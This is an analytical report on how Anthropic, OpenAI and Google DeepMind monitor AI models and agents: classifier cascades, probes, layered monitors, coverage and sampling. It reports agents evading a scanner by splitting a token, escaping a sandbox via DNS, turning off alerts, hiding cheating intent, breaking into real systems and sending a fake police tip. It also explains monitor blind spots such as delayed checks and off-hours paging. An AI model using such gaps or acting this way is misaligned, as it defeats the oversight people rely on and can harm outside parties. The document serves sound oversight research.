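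Testers found two high-risk vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts on the new system, less than half the previous rate. But the system used 50% more compute because it replaced the model that read the answers with a larger one, the size of Haiku.

### A light first stage, then a probe

To reduce computing, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front of the exchange classifier. The smaller one read all traffic and passed about 10% to the second stage, and only the second stage could refuse. This cascade used 5.4 times less computing than the single exchange classifier. Much of that saving came from updating the second-stage classifier, which cut computing threefold on its own, rather than from the cascade.

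The first stage cost about a third as much per exchange as the second. If the second stage costs 1 unit each time it runs, the first adds about 0.33 units to every exchange and the second adds 0.1 on average, so the first stage accounted for 77% of the total. Making the second stage cheaper would therefore have saved little more.

The final version uses a linear probe as its first stage. The probe runs while the model writes, which complicates its training. The training label applies to a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange can begin with perfectly harmless text. Standard training would teach the probe to be suspicious of that text too. Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's score over 16 tokens, giving $\bar z_t$ at token $t$, and multiply the training error at each token by the weight

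$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}}}.$$

Tokens with low scores then have almost no effect on training, so the probe can rate a harmless opening as harmless without penalty. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange gets a large weight and a heavy penalty. This suits a blocking system, where a single flag can end the answer.

The researchers tested this probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against it, nearly the same share as against a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging the two scores worked better than using either alone. The errors of the probe and the separate classifier overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers, which agrees with Anthropic's 2025 comparison of low-compute classifiers.

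For this reason, the final version keeps the probe's score after the first stage. When the probe passes on an exchange, the system computes

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

and refuses if the result is too high.

Anthropic ran the system as a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, scoring the traffic without acting on the scores. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic on to the next stage. Because the probe costs almost nothing to run, the average cost per exchange fell from about 0.43 units to about 0.055, which matches the eightfold saving the paper reports.

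### Which baseline each figure uses

The table gives each system's added computing as a percentage of what the separate input and output classifiers added.

| System | Added computing | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
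| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The paper's headline 40-fold reduction in computing compares the final system with the exchange classifier, which uses the most computing of the four. Compared with the separate input and output classifiers, the reduction is about 29-fold. The paper also mentions a 100-fold reduction, but that compares the cascade with running the Haiku 4.5 classifier on every exchange in a weapons-related test set. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the computing for Claude Opus 4.

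The baseline matters even more for refusals. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% is the rise in refusals in the 2025 sample of 5,000 conversations, which was not statistically significant and was measured with a classifier for chemical weapons alone. The table shows that the separate classifiers refused 0.073% of production traffic, and the drop from that rate is about a third. The final system also refuses more than either of the two versions before it. It would refuse about 5,000 of 10 million exchanges, compared with about 3,600 for the cascade without a probe. The probe made the system much cheaper to run but seems to have caused a few more refusals, though the four systems guarded different models and may have seen different traffic.

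Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking a system whose first stage was a probe, and none of them found a universal jailbreak. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. These results are encouraging, especially because earlier tests of probes had mostly used attacks written against other defences.

But testers found so few vulnerabilities that the ranking of the four systems is uncertain. If the final system were no more robust than the separate classifiers, testers would still find at most one vulnerability in more than a tenth of campaigns of this size. Its advantage over the cascade without a probe could easily be due to chance. Anthropic also changed the rewards and replaced half the test questions between the second and third campaigns. The final system seems about as robust as the more expensive ones, and perhaps more so.

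A bounty programme can also miss attacks. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the cascade that had no probe, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### The price of a false alarm at each stage

Out of every 10 million exchanges, the probe passes on about 550,000 for a second look, and the whole system refuses about 5,000. If the probe refused everything it now passes on, it would refuse about one exchange in 18, which would make the product unbearable for ordinary users.

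When the probe raises a false alarm, the second classifier runs once and the user gets an answer as usual. Doubling the share of traffic that the probe passes on would roughly double the system's computing, from about 1% of the main model's to about 2%, whereas doubling the final refusal rate would refuse another 5,000 people's requests. It therefore makes sense to set the first threshold low enough to catch nearly every known attack, as Cunningham and colleagues did with the first stage of their cascade. The 2025 prototype had no second stage to check what the first flagged, so when its designers favoured robustness over convenience, it refused 44% of traffic.

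Lowering the first threshold has some effect on users, because it sends more exchanges to the second stage, which may wrongly refuse some of them. Most refusals are probably wrong already. At a base rate of one in 100,000, at least 98% of the 5,000 refusals would be false alarms.

Anthropic has since made false alarms less of a problem for users as well. When the classifiers block a request to Claude Fable 5 or 5.1, two of its most capable models of 2026, Anthropic usually lets its next-most-capable model answer instead, which it calls a fallback. A wrongly flagged user then gets a weaker answer rather than none, though this is still a nuisance if it happens often. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) announced an update that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. If the requests that no longer trigger a fallback were harmless,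 at least that share of the earlier biology flags were false alarms.

### Coverage and the limits of a single exchange

The classifiers don't cover all of Anthropic's traffic. According to Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, they guarded Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. Haiku 4.5 and older, weaker models did not have them because Anthropic judged that those models added little catastrophic risk. Some vetted users were also exempt, including up to 10,000 at one life sciences company. These exemptions spare biologists many false alarms, but they make a stolen exempt account valuable. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch for markets in stolen access keys.

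Both papers deal almost entirely with weapons of mass destruction, so their error rates may not hold for fraud or cyberattacks. Anthropic has since widened the range of harms it covers, and on Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 it runs classifiers for cybersecurity, biology, work on building frontier language models, and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). These classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results. NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products, reports that the cybersecurity safeguards use the same design, a probe followed by a trained classifier.

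Nearly all the evidence on performance comes from Anthropic, which built the classifiers, chose the test questions and graded the answers. The British and American governments' AI institutes and FAR.AI, a research organisation, also attacked versions of the newer system, but *Constitutional Classifiers++* doesn't report their results separately. People outside Anthropic can't work out from the published figures how much real misuse gets through.

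The classifiers also judge each exchange or conversation separately, but Anthropic expects that someone without expertise would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a biological weapon. Sharma and colleagues used a simple mathematical model to estimate how much protection separate judgements give over that time. They assumed a process of 50 steps, each with a 95% chance of success given full help from the AI and a 50% chance given half the detail. Without classifiers, someone would complete all 50 steps about 8% of the time. If the classifiers allowed full help on 60% of steps and half the detail on the rest, the average chance per step would be 77%, and the chance of finishing would fall to about two in a million.

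That calculation assumes the attacker gets one try at each step. The researchers acknowledge that real people could recover from some errors by asking again, and a classifier with no memory treats each new attempt as the first. In its 2025 post, Anthropic suggested watching for users who repeatedly set off the classifiers. A year later, it said in its risk report that it had put less emphasis on after-the-fact monitoring for chemical and biological misuse because the results weren't actionable enough. For Opus 5 and 5.5, it considers signals of how far it can trust an account so that it can block fewer legitimate requests. An attacker could still spread the questions over several accounts, so that each classifier judges only a small part of the project.

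## OpenAI's four-layer monitoring of its own agents

Anthropic's classifiers check what customers ask and what a model answers, whereas OpenAI has built a cascade to catch its own agents doing things nobody at the company authorised. Some of these agents write code for staff, while others take tests or practise tasks as part of their training. A run can last hours or days, so the monitor has to judge a long series of actions rather than a single answer.

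### One strong model reads everything

In March 2026, OpenAI was monitoring its internal coding agents with its strongest model at the time, GPT-5.4 Thinking, with no cheaper first stage. The model read almost every transcript after the fact, including the chain of thought, and passed the more serious cases to people. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site, reported that the monitor had read tens of millions of transcripts in five months. About 1,000 of them raised alerts of moderate severity, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. None raised an alert at the highest level, which OpenAI reserved for rare and more serious misalignment such as coherent scheming, where a model consistently and secretly works towards its own aims.

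A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, which one person could review in a little over half an hour at five minutes each. Human review was therefore a small part of the cost, and most of the rest was the computing needed for a strong model to read everything.

The absence of highest-level alerts is harder to interpret. Perhaps no agent was scheming, or perhaps the monitor couldn't recognise scheming. OpenAI had no confident measure of what the monitor missed. A monitor so similar to the agents might also fail to report them. That risk seems small for the misbehaviour OpenAI had mostly seen, in which agents were too eager to finish a task and worked around whatever stood in the way. It would be much larger for scheming, which the highest level was meant to catch.

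By July, OpenAI had added a monitor that could intervene. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods, which kept trying when earlier models would have given up. In one case, a security scanner blocked the model's attempt to use an access token. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when its program ran, which hid the whole token from the scanner. Each step could look acceptable to a monitor that judged one action at a time.

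OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that follows the whole run. When this monitor suspects that the model is getting around a restriction, it can pause the session and ask the user to look. If the alarm is false, the user lets the work continue. OpenAI then reran a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed low-severity. One miss was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on a machine, which did no damage only because it timed out.

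No one watches an agent's session during training, so OpenAI can't ask a user and needs another way to get a person's attention.

### From probes to investigators

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published on 29 October 2026, describes a larger system with four layers, numbered 0 to 3. Layer 0 consists of activation probes with a low threshold. They send everything they flag to Layer 1, along with a random 5% of what they don't flag.

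Frontier reinforcement learning and internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the probes and go straight to Layer 1. Frontier reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which OpenAI's most capable models attempt tasks and receive rewards for success. NDTV Profit attributes the exemption to the sensitivity of the probes, which may mean that they flagged so much of this work that filtering it saved little. Probes are also hard to use during reinforcement learning because each probe fits one model, and training keeps changing the model.

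At the illustrative prices used earlier, where the expensive monitor costs 1 unit per case and a basic cascade averages 0.051, skipping the probes makes monitoring about 20 times as expensive. In return, no harmful case can be missed at the first stage. The expense is easiest to justify during training, because OpenAI says it is less certain of a model's alignment then and relies more on containment and monitoring.

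Layer 1 is a language model that reviews the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation. According to Diario TI, this reviewer has the same context the agent had when it acted. Reviewing recent activity takes much less computation than rereading a long run at every check. But by the time the later steps of a slow plan look suspicious, the early ones may no longer be part of the activity under review.

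Layer 2 is an agent that investigates what Layer 1 flags. It can read the other agent's entire history, look up the purpose of an evaluation, and write and run code in a closed environment to examine the evidence. The purpose matters because OpenAI tests its models' hacking skills, and the commands of an agent told to break into a practice server during a test may look exactly like those of a real attack.

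OpenAI runs two versions of this investigator. The security version looks for incidents that someone may need to stop, such as an agent escaping its closed environment. The alignment version looks for behaviour worth studying, even if it poses no immediate danger. Alignment reviewers then compare reports from many cases to find recurring patterns.

Layer 3 applies to sensitive work, including reinforcement learning, evaluations and internal Codex use. It compares the transcript with network logs, other machine records and information from past incidents before the security investigator decides whether to alert a person. A network log can show that an agent's machine contacted an outside server even if nothing in the transcript mentions it. It can also show that an agent's alarming commands never left the practice network, which clears the agent. For work that skips Layer 3, the security investigator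 in Layer 2 can alert people directly.

Each added layer removes false alarms but also loses some real cases. If each of the four layers caught 95% of the harmful cases that reached it, together they would catch about 81%. Without the probes, the other three would catch about 86%. The later layers have more evidence and may catch more than 95%, but they can't recover cases that the Layer 1 reviewer misses.

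### The random 5%

The random sample is expensive. If $p$ is the share of traffic that the probes flag and $s$ is the share of the remainder that OpenAI samples, the average cost of the first two stages is

$$C = c_1 + \bigl(p + s(1-p)\bigr)\,c_2.$$

In the earlier example, the probe flags 5% of traffic and the average cost is 0.051. Sampling 5% of the other 95% adds 0.0475, which nearly doubles the total to 0.0985. The relative increase is smaller if the probe flags more traffic. At 30%, within the range McKenzie and colleagues suggested for a first filter, the sample adds 0.035 to a cost of 0.301, or about 12%.

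The sample directly catches very little additional harm. If the probes and the Layer 1 reviewer each have 95% recall, together they catch about 90.2% of harmful cases. The sample picks up one in 20 of the cases the probes miss, which raises the total to only about 90.5%. OpenAI could use the same computing to lower the probe threshold and pass on the most suspicious 9.75% of traffic, which would almost certainly catch more.

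The sample lets OpenAI estimate how much the probes miss. OpenAI is still assessing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar forms of misalignment, and it can't learn that from the cases they flag. Suppose there are 10 million transcripts a day, of which 100 are harmful, and the probes miss five of those each day. Over a 30-day month they miss 150. The sample would contain seven or eight of these, and the reviewer would recognise about seven. Dividing seven by the 5% sampling rate and by the reviewer's 95% recall gives an estimate of about 147.

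Such an estimate is rough, because in another month the reviewer might find four or ten by chance, which would put the estimate between about 84 and 210. Someone also has to confirm the finds, because the sample would contain more than 14 million harmless transcripts a month, and even a very low false positive rate would produce more false finds than true ones.

The sample is of little use for measuring very rare behaviour. Even if a month's sample turned up no harmful cases, the probes could still have missed up to 60 that month, at 95% confidence. The estimate also leaves out harmful cases that both the probes and the reviewer miss. To check the reviewer in the same way, OpenAI would have to send a random share of the cases the reviewer clears to the Layer 2 investigator.

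A 1% sample would cost a fifth as much and make the margin of error a little over twice as wide. A large sample makes sense while the probes are new, and OpenAI could reduce it once it has a good idea of what they miss. It would still need to keep sampling, because a new model or kind of task could make the old estimate wrong.

### When checks run and whom they reach

For frontier reinforcement learning and internal Codex, Layer 1 runs when the agent ends its turn and hands back control, and whenever it summarises its earlier work to make room in its context window (the limited amount of text it can process at once). Checking only at the end of a turn is not enough, because an outside review of an earlier version found that an agent could delay its check indefinitely by continuing to act. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

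Where paging is on, a high-priority alert typically reaches the security and training teams within 15 minutes. With checks every 30 minutes, an agent that did something harmful just after one check might have about 45 minutes before a person heard of it. Outside working hours, whether anyone hears of it depends on the type of work.

| Internal work | First monitor | Comparison with network logs | Paging |
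|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier reinforcement learning | Layer 1 reviewer | yes | at any hour |
| Codex | Layer 1 reviewer | yes | off |
| Evaluations | probes | yes | working hours |
| Other work | probes | if sensitive | working hours |

These gaps exist because the system raises too many false alarms for OpenAI to keep paging on around the clock for everything. In the earlier table of false positive rates, even the best monitor raised about 100 false flags a day. Paging someone for each flag would interrupt them about every 14 minutes, day and night. Axelsson's worry that a security officer will stop trusting the alarm applies even more to someone the alarm keeps waking.

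OpenAI now pages people about evaluations only during working hours, which cover about a quarter of the week. The July incident began in evaluations, and when OpenAI replayed it, the new monitors gave about 30 hours of warning. Friday evening to Monday morning is more than 60 hours, so a similar warning could go unread until it was too late, unless it also stopped the agents automatically.

Some critical alerts automatically pause the affected work. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed guidelines for what a developer should have in place before continuing a frontier training run. They include live monitoring with high recall and an alert system that can page a person on call and pause the run, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, which is also the only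 work for which alerts page someone at any hour.

OpenAI is also working on a safeguard that would pause activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. This would help most at night, when a false alarm would waste some computing time instead of waking somebody. The safeguard would also pause the activity if an alarm was real and nobody answered it. However, pausing a large training run is expensive, so OpenAI would still need critical alerts to be fairly precise.

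IT Home (2026), a Chinese technology news site, reports that OpenAI has built a "Control Room" that halts further model output from a research workload within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. That is negligible compared with the delays before the instruction is given. The control is built into the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each research project having its own way to shut down.

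OpenAI also runs a version of the system on customers' use of tools with models that pass its critical threshold for cybersecurity. This version can pause the conversation and show the user what it found, and business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. OpenAI doesn't routinely send these flagged cases to its own reviewers, which spares it the review work and gives customers more privacy. This approach makes sense when an agent acts against its user's wishes, but it offers much less protection if the user is causing the harm.

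### The September escape

On 20 September 2026, a model in a closed training environment reached the internet through DNS, the system that looks up the numerical address behind a website's name. A configuration mistake had left this route open. A closed environment may still allow DNS lookups, and an agent can send information out by putting it in the name it looks up, then read the reply.

The monitors flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* notes that this let the team investigate before the run ended. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days while it strengthened their containment.

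This was a real escape rather than a replay, so it is the best public evidence that the whole chain can work, from the agent's action to a person who could stop it. The escape happened on a Sunday, and under the rules OpenAI described in October, no one would have been paged until Monday if it had happened during an evaluation.

But recall is hard to estimate from one success. The case became known because the monitors flagged it, and a similar escape that they missed might never have come to light. The monitors didn't prevent the escape, since the model had already reached the internet when they raised the alarm, but they shortened the time it had to do damage.

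### Testing the monitors

OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. It also has people try to defeat them and audits current internal traffic. Recorded incidents are realistic, but they include only cases that somebody noticed, and a monitor improved after an incident should do well on a replay of it. Simulated attacks can cover dangers that haven't happened yet, though real agents may behave differently. An audit of current traffic avoids these problems, but harmful cases are so rare that it may find very few.

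In these tests, monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than monitors built on two other versions of the model, Terra and Luna. OpenAI acknowledges that this was partly because it had refined the monitor's instructions for Sol. A fair comparison would need instructions refined for each model, so the result doesn't show how many more cases OpenAI would miss by using a different model.

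Diario TI notes that OpenAI didn't publish its detection rates. Without them, nobody outside the company can calculate any layer's recall, and the sample of unflagged traffic can't reassure outsiders unless OpenAI releases the results. Independent testing could help. monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that outside evaluators work inside a developer and test its claims about monitoring, and they mention a first pilot at OpenAI.

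The tests also need to cover agents that interfere with the monitors. *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reported in October that OpenAI had found its agents weakening an internal monitoring system and turning off alerts during two coding tasks. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend keeping transcripts in storage that doesn't allow changes, so that investigators can trust the record, but this doesn't prevent agents from turning off alerts.

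### Keeping the monitors out of training

OpenAI avoids using monitors that detect cheating to lower a model's reward during training. *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that models often openly state an intention to cheat in their chain of thought. When researchers penalised such thoughts, most of the cheating continued and the models learned to hide their intent.

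Suppose, for example, that cheating on a hard task earns 1 point, while honest attempts earn 0.3 on average because most of them fail. The developer subtracts 1 point whenever the monitor sees a plan to cheat in the chain of thought. Cheating openly now earns nothing and honest work still earns 0.3, but cheating without writing about it earns the full point. Training strengthens whatever earns the most, so it favours hidden cheating, and the monitor misses more cheating as its alerts become less frequent.

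When a training sample sets off a misalignment monitor, OpenAI therefore leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the sample in training. If it removed flagged samples, the only cheating still rewarded would be the cheating the monitor had missed. The monitors also run separately from training, so training doesn't have to wait for an investigation to finish.

The drawback is that a model can still earn a reward for misbehaving. To prevent this, OpenAI's September guidelines recommend cleaning up the training tasks and adjusting the automatic graders, which set the rewards, so that they penalise attempts to exploit a task. The graders should not have access to the chain of thought, so that a model loses points for what it did and can't avoid the penalty by writing less about its plans. This works only when the grader can detect the cheating from the result, and developers most want to read the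 model's reasoning when the grader can't.

Even so, some pressure on the model remains. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, explains that the company tracks misalignment flags during training and uses them to decide whether to continue or change a run. If staff keep changing the training until flags become rare, the resulting model may misbehave less, or it may misbehave in ways the monitors no longer catch. A few such decisions in a run put far less pressure on the model than penalizing every sample would, and a company that ignored the flags would have little reason to collect them.

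The chain of thought may become less informative. According to Diario TI, OpenAI says its advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra, have gained more control over what they reveal there. That makes the network logs in Layer 3 more useful, because they record a connection even if the agent leaves it out of its reasoning. But Layer 3 compares the logs only with cases that earlier layers have already flagged, and for frontier training the first of those layers is a model that reads the transcript.

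## How much agent activity is watched at all

OpenAI's monitoring layers can check only the activity that reaches them. Diario TI (2026) compared what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by 30 October 2026 about monitoring their own agents. OpenAI is the only one of the three with an outside estimate of the share of agent activity its monitoring covers, and that estimate leaves out a good deal.

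### What reached OpenAI's monitor

The estimate comes from METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of advanced AI, and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. Each had one researcher inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. The exercise focused partly on how much of the agents' work OpenAI monitored (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*). The researchers could read OpenAI's code and the monitor's instructions, and they interviewed about a dozen staff. The findings, published on 22 October, describe the system as it stood on 21 July, before OpenAI finished expanding it.

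Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) sets out what the figures count.

| Estimate | Traffic it describes |
|---|---|
| 75% to 94% eligible for monitoring | internal agents using the Responses API, with models at least as strong as GPT-5.5 |
| 99.2% eligible | the part of that traffic that comes from Codex |
| about 10% unmonitored | eligible Codex traffic from May to July |

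The Responses API lets programs send requests to OpenAI's models. "Eligible" means that OpenAI intended the traffic to reach a monitor, but a bug or an overloaded system that drops some checks could still keep it from getting there. The reviewers considered the 75% to 94% range substantially uncertain in both directions.

The share of Codex traffic that is eligible is above the top of the overall range, so the share for the other agents must be below the overall figure, however much of the traffic comes from Codex. If Codex made up half of the traffic, only 51% to 89% of the rest would be eligible. Codex's real share of the traffic could be quite different.

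Some activity was lost at a later stage, where OpenAI's monitor skipped the points at which a Codex agent summarised its earlier work. OpenAI's staff had already noticed the problem, and the company fixed it during the review. OpenAI hadn't logged the data needed to measure the loss, so the reviewers could only estimate that it was probably on the order of 10%.

The 10% loss applies only to Codex, so taking 90% of the first range, which gives 68% to 85%, would understate how much of the total traffic the monitor read. If Codex made up half of the traffic, the loss would lower the total by about five percentage points, to between 70% and 89%, and if it made up a tenth, by only one point. For Codex alone, multiplying 99.2% by 90% gives about 89%. That is a fair rough estimate, though a loss "on the order of" 10% could easily be 5% or 20%.

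These figures exclude agents that ran on OpenAI's internal research inference service, a separate route to its models. METR couldn't determine how much traffic that service carried. If it carried as much as the Responses API and none of it was monitored, true coverage would be half the estimate. The monitoring system also didn't cover reinforcement learning runs when the review began, although OpenAI told METR that it had monitored some of them between March and June.

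According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI had said in March that less than 0.1% of its coding-agent traffic was outside the monitor's coverage. Some of the difference between that figure and the 10% estimate may be a real change, since the 10% estimate starts in May. But a company can also honestly report almost complete coverage while a tenth of its traffic goes unread, if it counts the traffic it meant to monitor.

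The missing tenth came from long runs, because an agent has to summarise its work when its context window fills up. OpenAI's most worrying examples of agents working around restrictions came from a model built for long runs. Coverage of harmful activity may therefore have been lower than coverage of Codex traffic as a whole.

Information that OpenAI showed the reviewers suggested that the monitor failed on fewer than 0.2% of the requests it received, and it could read the agent's full record, with minor exceptions. The reviewers found several ways in which agents could have avoided monitoring. OpenAI reports that it has fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers haven't checked the fixes.

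Diario TI reports that OpenAI has since expanded the system to monitor models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra in every reinforcement learning run, evaluation and environment with tools. That would close the largest known gap, which left July's cybersecurity evaluations unmonitored. The METR and Redwood exercise didn't measure the expanded system, so the only evidence for the new coverage is OpenAI's own account.

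### Anthropic's partial reading

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* describes monitors that read transcripts of the company's internal AI use after the fact. The monitors are weaker models than the agents they check, which presumably keeps the cost down. Anthropic says that most high-risk internal use takes place where these monitors run, but it doesn't publish a percentage.

Anthropic reads only a 0.2% sample of some of the traffic, including the cybersecurity evaluations in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The evaluations also ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic normally uses to prevent misuse of its released models.

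In a review that began on 23 July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, the earliest from April. In August it found a fourth, from January. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access, which the company came across while collecting transcripts to share with METR.

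On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on an evaluation in which it had to create and run examples of using web pages. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) reports that it found a page about an unsolved killing, filled in a form with an invented tip and sent it to the police. The model's instructions ruled out several sensitive actions but didn't mention submitting forms. Anthropic says the message was classified as spam and never reached the investigation. The company discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and disclosed it on 9 October.

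METR reviewed the misalignment section of the August report that same month. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) judged the risk low, mainly because the models' abilities are limited and less because of the safeguards. They noted reduced coverage in some areas and human review that ran days behind. They call their review relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so the review adds no independent measurement of coverage.

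A delay of several days is too long to stop most agents in the act, since many tasks take an agent minutes or hours. But it can't explain a delay of 72 days. More likely, no monitor read the transcript of the police tip for most of that time, or a monitor read it and didn't flag it. Fixing the first problem requires more coverage, while fixing the second requires a better monitor or a clearer rule about what agents may do on real websites.

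Gaps in coverage can last a long time because a monitor that receives no traffic raises no alarms, just like one that receives only harmless traffic. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal security blog ai.rud.is, notes that the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological misuse, which it hadn't noticed at the time. A daily count of how many transcripts each tool produces and how many reach a monitor would be a cheap way to catch such gaps.

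### What a small sample can find

Suppose a monitor reads a random share $s$ of all transcripts, and $n$ of the transcripts contain a particular fault. Each of those has a chance of $1-s$ of staying out of the sample. If the choices are independent, the chance that the sample contains at least one is

$$1-(1-s)^n.$$

At Anthropic's rate of 0.2%, it takes about 346 faulty transcripts for an even chance of reading one.

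| Share sampled | Chance of reading a single event | Events needed for an even chance | Events needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.2% | about 346 | about 1,500 |
| 1% | 1% | about 69 | about 298 |
| 5% | 5% | about 14 | about 58 |
| 50% | 50% | 1 | about 4 |

The figures in the table are for a monitor that recognises every fault it reads. If it recognises only half of them, the effective rate at 0.2% sampling is 0.1%, and it takes about 693 events to have an even chance of catching at least one fault.

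The events also have to be independent. If the developer samples whole transcripts, an agent that does 1,000 harmful things in one run counts as one event, and the developer still has only a 0.2% chance of seeing any of them. A sample of single actions would probably include at least one of the 1,000, but the monitor would have to judge it without seeing the rest of the run.

A small sample is enough to find and measure frequent faults. If one run in 100 deletes files it should have kept, a 0.2% sample of 10 million runs would contain 20,000 runs, about 200 of them with the fault. Reviewers would find it almost at once and could estimate how common it is to within about 14%. Reading the other 99.8% would make the estimate more precise but would hardly change what anyone did about the fault.

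Even a fault that occurs once a day would take 500 days, on average, to appear in the sample. For a single grave act, such as a break-in or the theft of a model's weights, the chance that the sample includes it equals the sampling rate. A developer that read half of all activity would still have a 50% chance of missing it.

Anthropic's break-ins illustrate the difference. If each of the four incidents had been a single transcript, a 0.2% sample would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of them. After finding the fourth, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. A cheap first scan checked all of them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then read the 9.2 million it picked out. That was about 2% of the total, nearly ten times as many as a 0.2% sample would contain. The search found all four incidents again and no others as serious.

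Anthropic began this search knowing what kind of incident to look for, an advantage that monitors often lack. A scan for internet access wouldn't find an agent that quietly sabotaged code on a closed machine. Anthropic discovered the police tip nearly three weeks after publishing the results of this search. The tip was less serious and doesn't contradict those results, but it suggests that even a very large search can miss things.

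The amount of activity to read is also growing quickly. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October, 62% more than in September, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, found a similar pace for the research organisation Epoch AI. If traffic doubled each month and a developer's budget for reading it stayed the same, a 0.2% sample would shrink to 0.025% after three months. The developer would still find common faults about as easily, because their number would grow with the traffic. But the chance that the sample included any one grave act would fall from one in 500 to one in 4,000.

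Anthropic now relies less on sampling to catch the most dangerous actions. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has also restricted internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its controls work, which reduces the harm that a run nobody reads can do.

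### Google DeepMind's three measures

Google DeepMind proposed in June to judge monitoring by its coverage, its ability to detect harm and its response time, which closely match the factors in the earlier formula for after-the-fact monitoring. It is useful to report them separately because a developer can do well on one and badly on another. In an incident involving Claude Mythos 5, METR found that a monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the chain of thought and about 50% when it couldn't. Full coverage would have been worth very little with the monitor that read the chain of thought, perhaps because the model's written justifications misled it.

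DeepMind has also tried a prototype that reviewed about a million tasks by coding agents after the fact. Most of what it flagged came from misunderstandings or excessive eagerness, with no sign of hostile intent. OpenAI has reported something similar about its own agents. Unless DeepMind also gives the total number of tasks its agents did over the same period, we can't tell what share of their work was reviewed.

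METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an earlier assessment of misalignment risk at four companies, including Google. But Diario TI found no published outside review of DeepMind's monitoring like METR's reviews of the other two developers.

### What an outside evaluator should test

The proposal by monika_j and Hobbhahn for evaluators who work inside a developer comes from Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models. It separates three claims, about coverage, detection and honesty, that each need a different kind of test.

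To test coverage, an evaluator needs to list every place where agents run, then check whether the agents' records reach a monitor. One way to check is to plant marked transcripts. If an evaluator planted 300 at random points in the traffic and all of them arrived, they could be 95% confident that coverage was at least 99%. The list is the weak point, because nobody can plant transcripts in a system they don't know about. Even with access to OpenAI's code, the METR and Redwood researchers couldn't determine the size of one of the main routes to its models.

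To test how well a monitor detects failures, Apollo Research recommends tasks in which researchers can be certain whether the failure is present, such as an ordinary main task paired with a harmful side task. They can then calculate the monitor's recall from its verdicts on those runs, at least for the kinds of harm that somebody thought to build into a task.

Such tasks can't show whether a monitor is honest about real cases. An evaluator can check this by having people, or a model from another company, reread a sample of the real transcripts that the monitor cleared. This would expose a monitor that often withheld cases, but probably not one that withheld a single serious case, because a small sample is likely to miss any given transcript.

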